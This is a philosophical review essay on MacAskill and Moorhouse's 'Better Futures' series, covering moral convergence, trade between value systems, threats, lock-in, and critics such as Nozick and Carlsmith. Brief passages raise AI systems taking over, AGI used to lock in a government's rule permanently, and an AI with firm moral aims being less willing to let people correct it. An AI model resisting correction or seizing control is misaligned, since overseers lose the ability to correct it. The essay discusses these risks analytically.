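Self-interested wants tend to run out sooner than altruistic ones, so abundance might make people more altruistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse write a person's utility as *f*(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is spending on oneself, *y* is spending on others and *f* flattens as *x* grows. If *f*(*x*) = 100√*x*, someone with 2,500 units of wealth spends it all on themselves, while someone with 250,000 also spends 2,500 on themselves and gives away the other 99%. In a society millions of times richer than ours, even people with weak altruistic preferences could therefore spend nearly everything on others. But the same reasoning applies to any preference that doesn't run out. People might instead want ever more copies of themselves, galaxies to collect, or a bigger monument than their rival's.

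Billionaires' giving is the nearest thing to a test of whether people spend a larger share on altruism as they get richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse put billionaires' total wealth at $16 trillion, assume a 5% return, and compare the resulting $800 billion a year with about $50 billion in annual giving, or 6%. They take this as weak evidence that more wealth won't greatly increase the share that people spend on altruism. It is very weak evidence, because the $50 billion isn't a direct measure of billionaires' giving. According to the notes in *Convergence and Compromise*, it comes from an estimate that people with over $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022, and it assumes that billionaires give the same share of their assets as the rest of that group. It therefore can't show whether that share changes with wealth. Billionaires also reinvest most of their returns, and their giving may be 20–50%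 of what they actually spend.

A reader called OscarD raised a related hope in the comments on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the essay. People who are richer, happier and less damaged by childhood hardship may have more capacity to think about ethics. Moorhouse partly agreed, but replied that among the ultra-wealthy, ethics still competes with other leisure activities and social rivalry.

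Advanced AI could help by correcting factual errors and letting people explore where long reflection would take them, but they might not act on the result. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that long reflection would stop them favouring their partner over strangers, and buy the present anyway. Patient altruists could also gain influence by saving more than other people. But people with a mistaken ideology can be patient too, and the important decisions may come before the savings have grown much.

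### With or without moral facts

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument against convergence is meant to hold whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth may be so alien to what people want that they could learn it and feel no inclination to act on it. And if moral beliefs do motivate people, anyone who suspects that the truth would demand a lot of them has a reason not to find out, just as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity.

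If there are no such facts, people would be motivated by whatever they concluded after reflection, but there is little reason to expect everyone's conclusions to match. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some options to be far better than others, so a small disagreement could deprive each utilitarian of most of the value they hoped for. Some readers objected that after reflection they would want other people to get what they want too. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare relying on this to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend forever.

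The argument implies that shared human nature is too weak to make people converge on such a small target. Something else would have to lead different minds to the same view, such as much better arguments for it, or experiences whose goodness is obvious to whoever has them. Aliens and AI systems might then converge with humans too. *Dialogue*, a debate about whether there is a "natural abstraction" of good, includes the claim that the most advanced language models have recently grasped what goodness is, and no longer merely mirror human values. If true, that would be evidence that something besides human nature leads minds to the same view. But these models learned from human writing, so it is hard to tell whether they have discovered what goodness is or are imitating humans.

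The half of the argument that assumes moral facts is weaker, since it shows how people might resist the truth but not that they would. OscarD suggested that a few people who seek the truth could gradually persuade everyone else. Moorhouse replied that this works only if better moral views are also more persuasive on average, and that bad ideas may spread more easily. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, add that avoiding moral truth has a drawback, since people who isolate themselves to protect their convictions may die without passing them on, while people who preach risk being persuaded. They accept that this leads to progress only if open debate favours true ideas over catchy ones, and neither side has evidence on that. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a forum post from April 2026, questions a different assumption, that people reach correct moral views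 through reflection. If they reach them in some other way, that is what people should encourage.

### A minority aims at the good and trades

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely route to a mostly-great future is for some people to converge on the right values and bargain with the rest. The group that converges could be as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today. In a simple moral trade, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

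The gains from trade could be enormous in space. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and a small group of total utilitarians wants as many flourishing lives as possible. Owning 1% of every galaxy would give the utilitarians about 1% of what they want, but trading their share of the Milky Way for the other 20 billion or so galaxies would give them almost all of it. The majority would also get nearly everything it wants, because it has little use for those other galaxies. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, also from April 2026, Moorhouse saw a possible bargain of this kind between people who want the future to remain recognisably human and people who want something radically different.

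The deal fails if the majority also has linear values and wants every galaxy it can get. Suppose two such groups each own half of everything. One can gain a galaxy only if the other loses it. They could still both benefit from using everything for a "hybrid good", such as a society that is both blissful and wise. If the hybrid gave each group 90% of the value of its own favourite use, each would go from 50% to 90% of what it could get by owning everything. But linear views tend to have very particular favourites, and a hybrid worth less than half as much to each group as its favourite would leave both worse off than not trading. Even a perfect hybrid could only double what each group gets. Similar values don't necessarily help, since two believers who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

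If the correct view is linear, a lot depends on the share of resources its supporters have before they trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if 1 in *N* people are altruists, altruists make up about 10 in *N* of the people with roughly linear preferences. With one altruist per thousand people, that is 1%. For supporters of the correct view to reach half, one person in 20 would have to be an altruist, and all altruists would have to hold that view. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that trade matters only if some people but not all have correct values and those people have significant power, which may be unlikely. That is a fair criticism where everyone's values are linear, but if the majority is easy to satisfy, a very small share of resources may be enough.

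Goldstein and Salib object that groups with linear values could still gain from trade, because trade also increases total resources. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers. Both would gain by expanding sooner, since more of the cosmos becomes unreachable with each year of delay. Goldstein and Salib are right about this, but a group that starts with 1% of the resources would need about fifty times as much to make the future mostly great by its own standards, and faster rockets are unlikely to provide that.

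Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, describes a trade that works much better for people with linear values. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each values a galaxy of simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy of something everyone wants to exist, such as flourishing civilisations. Acting separately, they all spend their galaxies on simulations. If they all agree to switch, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, which each values a thousand times as much.

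Each owner would still prefer that everyone else switched while they kept their own simulations. A contract that needs everyone to sign fails if one person refuses, and one that needs only 90% tempts people to leave it to others. Someone who expected such a contract might even change their own values to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor therefore favour governments that can tax people for these purposes, with power spread widely. Under this scheme, people need to care much less about the good, but they still have to agree on what it is. They could just as easily agree to leave huge regions of space as nature preserves, which Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor count as having no value.

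### Threats

Bargaining also makes extortion possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. People with the right values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carries out a threat.

Carried-out threats could be worse still. Suppose 1% of all resources goes to the worst possible threats and the other 99% to the best possible uses. If bads and goods weigh the same, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. If bads weigh 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, which is worse than extinction. Both the 1% and the 100 are illustrative. In a footnote to the series' introduction, Forethought gives MacAskill's tentative weight for bads as 4 to 10 times that of goods, which would make the future worth 0.89 to 0.95. At those weights, threats would have to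 use 9% to 20% of all resources to cancel the good. On bounded views that count goods and bads separately, a much smaller share would be enough to ruin the future.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied value-destroying threats in depth. Little public work on them exists, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. If people could prevent these threats and nothing else got in the way, such as early lock-in or a few people holding all the power, MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade would fall short only on linear views.

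### No one aims at the good

Adam Smith wrote that we get our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because of their self-interest, not their benevolence. Few people have tried to make the whole world rich, yet it is far richer than it was a few centuries ago. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether people who want only what is best for themselves could similarly produce a near-best future.

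MacAskill and Moorhouse think people might reach a good future through self-interest if its value is the total wellbeing of everyone in it, and if goodness is a quality people recognise in their experiences, much as they recognise pain. Everyone would then tend to seek out the same wonderful experiences for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in both ideas but aren't confident in either. Even if both are true, the best experiences may be possible only for minds very unlike ours, and nobody has a self-interested reason to create joy they can't feel.

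If either idea is false, self-interest diverges further from the overall good. People have no selfish reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and may have one to create digital servants whose lives are poor. Smith's baker serves customers who can pay, but beings who don't exist yet can't pay anyone to create them. Goldstein and Salib are much more hopeful about markets, and suggest that people who expect to live for thousands of years would care about the distant future for their own sake. But they accept that such people would mostly invest in goods that benefit only themselves, with new technology as a partial exception.

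People with other motives could do good by accident, since almost any ambitious project requires knowledge and engineering, which may be good in themselves. But people who want knowledge only as a means will probably produce less of it than would be best, just as someone who buys books to read will end up with fewer than someone who wants to own as many as possible. All of this assumes that the target is narrow. An easygoing liberal could accept every point and still expect self-interested people to build a future that is good enough.

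### MacAskill's changing estimate

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Some of the arguments about convergence and trade persuaded him to raise this to nearly 10%, and after analysing them more closely he settled on 5–10%. This range is a judgement, not the result of a calculation in the essay. In the summary, he also sets aside the risk of astronomical suffering when explaining why he is now more optimistic. With Surviving still at 80%, the advantage of perfecting the surviving futures over ensuring survival rises from 36-fold to 76-fold if Flourishing is 5%, and to 396-fold if it is 1%.

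Moorhouse was similarly cautious in the April 2026 discussion thread, after a reader suggested that people's descendants will be so different from them that the future should be neutral in expectation. He listed several coherent reasons for optimism. Someone might trust future people to converge on what is valuable, or expect society to reflect much as they would. They might care only about their own corner of the universe, as long as nothing repugnant happens elsewhere. Or their values might be so easy for others to satisfy that they could get a great future through trade. He thought the series made these views less tenable than they first appear, but not hopeless.

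An average of 5–10% can also hide very different possibilities. Carl Shulman, commenting on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, argued that if value depends on many fragile factors, even a tenfold improvement might only take the future from a ten-billionth of its potential to a billionth. But if people would otherwise converge on a near-best future, preventing a disruption, such as a permanent dictatorship run on a whim, preserves almost all of that potential. MacAskill agreed where the optimism rests on convergence, but added that the future might still be fixable if its value depends on only about five factors.

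MacAskill and Moorhouse use similar reasoning to argue against seizing power for oneself. In a world without convergence, a person with a billionth of all power who increased it a hundredfold might raise the value of the future by one part in a million. In a world with broad convergence, where Flourishing is 10%, the same person could do as much good by raising humanity's chance of survival by one part in a hundred thousand. MacAskill thinks someone who devoted their life to it could raise it by more.

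## The case for letting the future unfold, and the reply

Even if agreement, trade and self-interest all fail to produce a near-best future, it doesn't follow that anyone should try to steer towards one. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought a fair framework for choosing was enough, whatever people then chose. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum would rather improve the society people already have than pursue a distant optimum. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suspects that some things are valuable partly because nobody controls them. Only the commenter was responding to *Better Futures*. Nozick's book dates from 1974 and Carlsmith's essays from 2024, so applying their ideas to the series takes some interpretation.

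### A framework for many utopias

Nozick ends *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like, with any inhabitants, but each of them can leave and create another world on the same terms. You couldn't keep a population of servants or admirers, because they would leave. A world is stable only if its members can't imagine another stable world where they would rather live. Nozick thinks the closest real equivalent is a minimal state, which protects people from force, theft and fraud and otherwise lets them form whatever communities they want, including communist or monastic ones, as long as nobody has to join.

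Nozick's first reason is that people differ too much for any one community to be best for all of them. He also thinks that even if there were a best community, nobody could design it in advance, so people should be free to try many, abandon the bad ones and copy the good ones. This is a reply to MacAskill and Moorhouse, since such a search can hit a small target that nobody can describe, much as natural selection produced flight. Nozick's view also goes further than easygoing liberalism. His followers need to claim only that nobody may impose a better result by force, not that the result of free choice would be mostly great.

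The search keeps the communities that people want to stay in, which may not be the best ones. Nozick saw part of this problem when he worried about children and about communities that hide the alternatives from their members. Technology could make the problem much worse. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that a future dictator could have citizens designed to approve of the regime. A right to leave wouldn't protect people who can't want to leave, and their staying wouldn't be evidence that their community is good.

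### Improving the ship

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching a near-best future to sailing for an uninhabited island. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a commenter named Rafael instead pictured society as a ship drifting through better and worse parts of the sea. The priority would then be to improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better parts. Rafael agrees that near-best futures are rare and favours ambitious changes to institutions, technology and even human moral psychology, but objects that, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's own account, a society that aims for the island will probably miss it. If both approaches miss, the one that improves conditions along the way seems better.

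Moorhouse agreed that the island is a confusing analogy. How well things go on the ship matters even if it never arrives, and the value of the voyage may depend on its course. He also found it fairly plausible that maximising the chance of a great future could be a bad strategy, for instance if it meant giving someone all the power and hoping they would decide well. But he thought of "make great futures more likely" as a rule of thumb for doing the most expected good, and he hoped that following it would mostly lead to the same actions as pursuing gradual improvement. For example, people taking either approach would oppose concentrating power.

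Rafael answered that the two can conflict, citing Gerald Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, in which the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the best outcome. The better choice then depends on how much value each would be expected to add. Suppose society is heading for a future worth 0.001 on the series' scale, and careful reform would certainly double that. Steering would do as much good if it raised the chance of a eutopia worth 0.9 by about 1 in 900. If the default were worth 0.4 and reform would raise it to 0.5, steering would have to raise the chance by 20 percentage points. Rafael accepts a fussy view, so the first case applies, and the objection succeeds only if nobody can reliably shift the odds by even 1 in 900, which could well be true.

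In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) also reject the idea that the future will be either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. If they are right, improving a mediocre future can be a sensible goal in itself.

### Wildness and control

Carlsmith's objection is harder to place on a scale. In his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he considers how agents with different values should treat one another, and when it is right to seek or share power. He uses "deep atheism" to mean a basic mistrust of both nature and raw intelligence, which he thinks can lead people to want extreme control over the universe.

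Carlsmith begins with the economist Robin Hanson's complaint that people worried about AI want too much control over future values. He finds some of it implausible, but thinks it points to a real discomfort. In the next essay, *An even deeper atheism*, he describes a tendency to regard more and more agents, humans included, as unfit to optimise the universe by their own values, even after reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument against convergence follows the same pattern, because it applies even to people who share a moral theory. Someone who accepts the argument has a motive to take control before anyone else does, though MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend trade and a wide spread of power.

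In *On green*, Carlsmith tries to say what such a person might be missing. "Green" is the colour of nature in the card game Magic: The Gathering, and he uses it for an attitude of restraint and respect towards what already exists. Part of this attitude is ordinary prudence. People who remake the world may know too little, violate others' rights, or waste effort on what they can't change. An optimiser can accept all of that, and may expect ignorance and wasted effort to become smaller problems as knowledge and power grow. Carlsmith thinks there would still be something to green beyond prudence.

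His main example is cutting down an ancient redwood for lumber. This seems wrong to him, but the usual explanations, such as undiscovered medicines, other people's enjoyment of the tree or the welfare of forest animals, don't match his reaction, and he doesn't believe the tree is conscious. He also retells the story of a God who could have had complete control but created free beings instead, because love requires someone else. On this view, a person who controlled everything would lose the chance to meet anything they hadn't put there. Carlsmith (2024), in *On attunement*, examines a related attitude of receptivity to meaning in the world.

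Carlsmith has serious doubts about green. He thinks it often leads to passivity, too little ambition for the future and too much reverence for the status quo. He quotes Ursula Le Guin's hope for a modest, stable society that lives within its means, and says people should aim for something far better. He wonders whether green can explain why curing cancer is acceptable if curing death is not, and whether he cares about the redwood only because it is big. He allows that it may be impossible to make the kind of respect he describes both coherent and compelling. The story about God has a further problem, because whoever creates a mind either chooses its values or leaves them to some other process. Carlsmith says the same is true of people who build AI.

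Carlsmith also discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *The Sword of the Good*, in which the Lord of Dark says that wizards talk about the balance of nature only when they don't want to help the poor and the sick. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this complaint. But the hero then gives unlimited power to the Lord of Dark, who means well but answers to nobody, and Carlsmith thinks readers should be suspicious of that too.

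### Why the future might not stay open

All three positions are more attractive if people can correct their mistakes later. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that they may soon be unable to. He rejects the view that the effects of anything short of extinction "wash out" over time. To refute it, he has to find effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is.

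He doubts that extinction is as special as his opponents suppose. If humans died out, he thinks there is a better than even chance that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives aliens about an even chance of settling this part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, another civilisation would replace ours three times out of four. If those replacements were as good as humanity on average, preventing extinction would be worth only a quarter of what it would be if nothing replaced us. People who still think preventing extinction matters enormously must believe that human civilisation would be better than the alternatives, so they are already making predictions about the quality of the far future.

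One way an institution could have lasting effects is if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can, enforced it. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants to make its constitution permanent. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution and gives it authority over military and police systems. The government stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no attack can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they haven't drifted from its goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Two rival countries could make a treaty permanent in a similar way if each could verify the other's systems.

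Nobody can yet give an AI system a goal reliably enough for this. But leaders wouldn't need a permanent solution at the start. A government that could secure itself for 10 years might use that time to find a way to stay in power for another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The other mechanism is the first claim on resources in space. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever takes it first can keep it indefinitely. Later trade could change who owns what, but the original shares would still strongly influence the result. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement begins would get almost everything, and an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. MacAskill thinks this could happen soon after an explosion in AI capabilities. By his estimate, minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output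 would be enough to launch small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every other reachable galaxy.

This is a serious problem for Nozick, whose theory of property lets people claim unowned things as long as nobody ends up worse off than if those things had stayed unowned. An unused galaxy seems to qualify, so a few early claimants could take most of the universe without violating anyone's rights. Other people would still be free to form communities, but would have very few resources to build them with.

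MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover, though this number is a personal judgement. History is a limited guide because past rulers died and couldn't choose their successors' values, and new technology might remove both limits. It is also unknown whether star systems are easier to defend than to attack.

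### When nobody chooses

An open future also doesn't guarantee that people get to choose it. Assadi (2023), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, considers an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but the same land supported more of them, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer.

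Something similar could happen to digital minds. They could copy and modify themselves easily, so competition might quickly favour those that worked hardest. In an extreme case, they might lose consciousness if it had no economic use. In space, settlers who used resources only to make more settlers could crowd out those who wanted anything else. Assadi thinks modern life makes this seem less likely than it is. Most people now live well above subsistence, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate every inefficient custom, but both conditions could end.

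Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, and a defensive advantage large enough for groups to ignore their competitors. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. For illustration, if there is a 50% chance of no world government, a 50% chance that coordination then also fails, and a 50% chance that the defensive advantage is then also too small, the minimum is 12.5%. Assadi doesn't endorse any particular estimate.

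All three safeguards also resemble things that MacAskill thinks could lock in the future: a global concentration of power, treaties enforced by AGI, and star systems that nobody can conquer. Avoiding uncontrolled competition may therefore mean accepting arrangements that nobody can undo. Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad, and notes that evolutionary processes have already produced much that is good. Someone who loves wildness might welcome an unplanned future, but settlers who do nothing but reproduce would behave like the invasive species to which Carlsmith compares a runaway AI.

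### Steering without a destination

MacAskill doesn't want anyone to choose an ideal society now. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026), he said that people know too little about the best future to aim directly at it. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he says that past utopias often look horrifying to later generations and that ours probably would too. Viatopia is meant to be a stage on the way to a good future. Someone lost in the wilderness can sensibly head for higher ground before knowing where to go next. A society in viatopia might have wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe, many options still open, and ways of making decisions that let better arguments win over time.

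He also rejects what Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering", which means solving the most urgent problems one by one without a larger vision. During a rapid transition to superintelligence, many huge problems would arrive together and people would need a way to rank them. They might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security. This is a good reply to Popper but a weaker one to Rafael, who does want a long-term direction and whose better ship sounds very much like viatopia.

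In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. A more practical precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the US to join. This may be the easiest of MacAskill's proposals to accept, since it doesn't depend on a theory of the good and should also appeal to people who favour gradual reform.

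He would also delay space settlement. A treaty could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system, or restrictions could begin once the space economy reached 1% of Earth's. But MacAskill thinks the world probably won't choose to delay. Moorhouse said in the discussion thread that he doesn't expect binding space treaties to hold, although he sees other ways to influence policy.

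MacAskill's most ambitious proposal is to build AI that reasons well about ethics and wants to do whatever is best, rather than following a fixed list of values. Such systems could advise people, and might still produce something good if they took over. He thinks it is easier to give AI a good enough method of moral reasoning than a good enough set of values, because an AI with a flawed method might use it to correct the flaws. That works only if using the method can reveal its flaws, and whether it can is much the same question as whether human reflection leads to the truth. MacAskill doubts that companies will build these systems, because companies want predictable models that avoid controversy. An AI with firm moral aims may also be less willing to let people correct it.

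If value is a product of several factors, its mean is higher when the factors' scores rise and fall together. MacAskill therefore accepts the awkward implication that one person making every important decision could be better than many people sharing them, even if that person did slightly worse on each. He gives several reasons not to seek such power, including that other people resist those who try to take it and that anyone who succeeds may behave less nobly than they expected. These reasons are sensible, but they are not part of the model, and Rafael's worry about gambling on a distant optimum is strongest here.

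MacAskill also wants viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, so somebody must have the power to protect it. Nozick would ask what those protectors are allowed to do to people who refuse to cooperate.

### What MacAskill can't absorb

MacAskill and Moorhouse can accommodate much of what their critics care about, because people can count openness and diversity as parts of a good future. Someone who thinks a wild galaxy is better than a settled one can say that the best feasible future leaves most of the cosmos as a nature preserve. MacAskill treats the share of star systems to set aside as an open question. People with these values may still agree that someone has to aim for a good future, even though they disagree with total utilitarians about what that future should be.

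Wildness could instead limit what people may do. Suppose that taking control of one wild planet would let someone create ten more wild planets. A person who counts wildness as a good to be increased should take control, while a person who thinks that wild things are not theirs to manage should refuse. Nozick treats rights as limits of this kind, so nobody may violate one person's rights even to prevent five similar violations. Carlsmith doesn't commit himself to such a rule, though his reaction to the redwood is closer to it than to wanting as many redwoods as possible.

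MacAskill doesn't require consequentialism, so a reader can use his scale to compare outcomes and still refuse to bring about the best one. But no score for wildness can represent that refusal, because a higher score would only make the ten extra planets more attractive. In a footnote to the introduction, Forethought also leaves aside whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process. If it must, some ways of steering would ruin the future they produced, and two futures identical from 2200 onwards could differ greatly in value because people agreed to one and an army imposed the other.

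For readers without such limits, the main question is whether steering works. MacAskill also considers doubt about this the strongest objection to his case. His 36-fold advantage for work on Flourishing disappears if the same effort solves 36 times less of that problem, as a share of the whole, than of the problem of survival. Nobody has measured either share. MacAskill says that he hasn't examined his proposals deeply and that many may prove misguided or even harmful. Assadi adds that competition is most worrying if leaders have little control over history, and in that case they probably can't do much to stop competition.

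Moorhouse is less concerned about this than MacAskill. In the discussion thread, he says that thinking about the far future rarely changes which projects he would choose at Forethought, because most of them could matter enormously within people's own lifetimes. That may justify the work even if its effects eventually fade, but that justification doesn't depend on eutopia.
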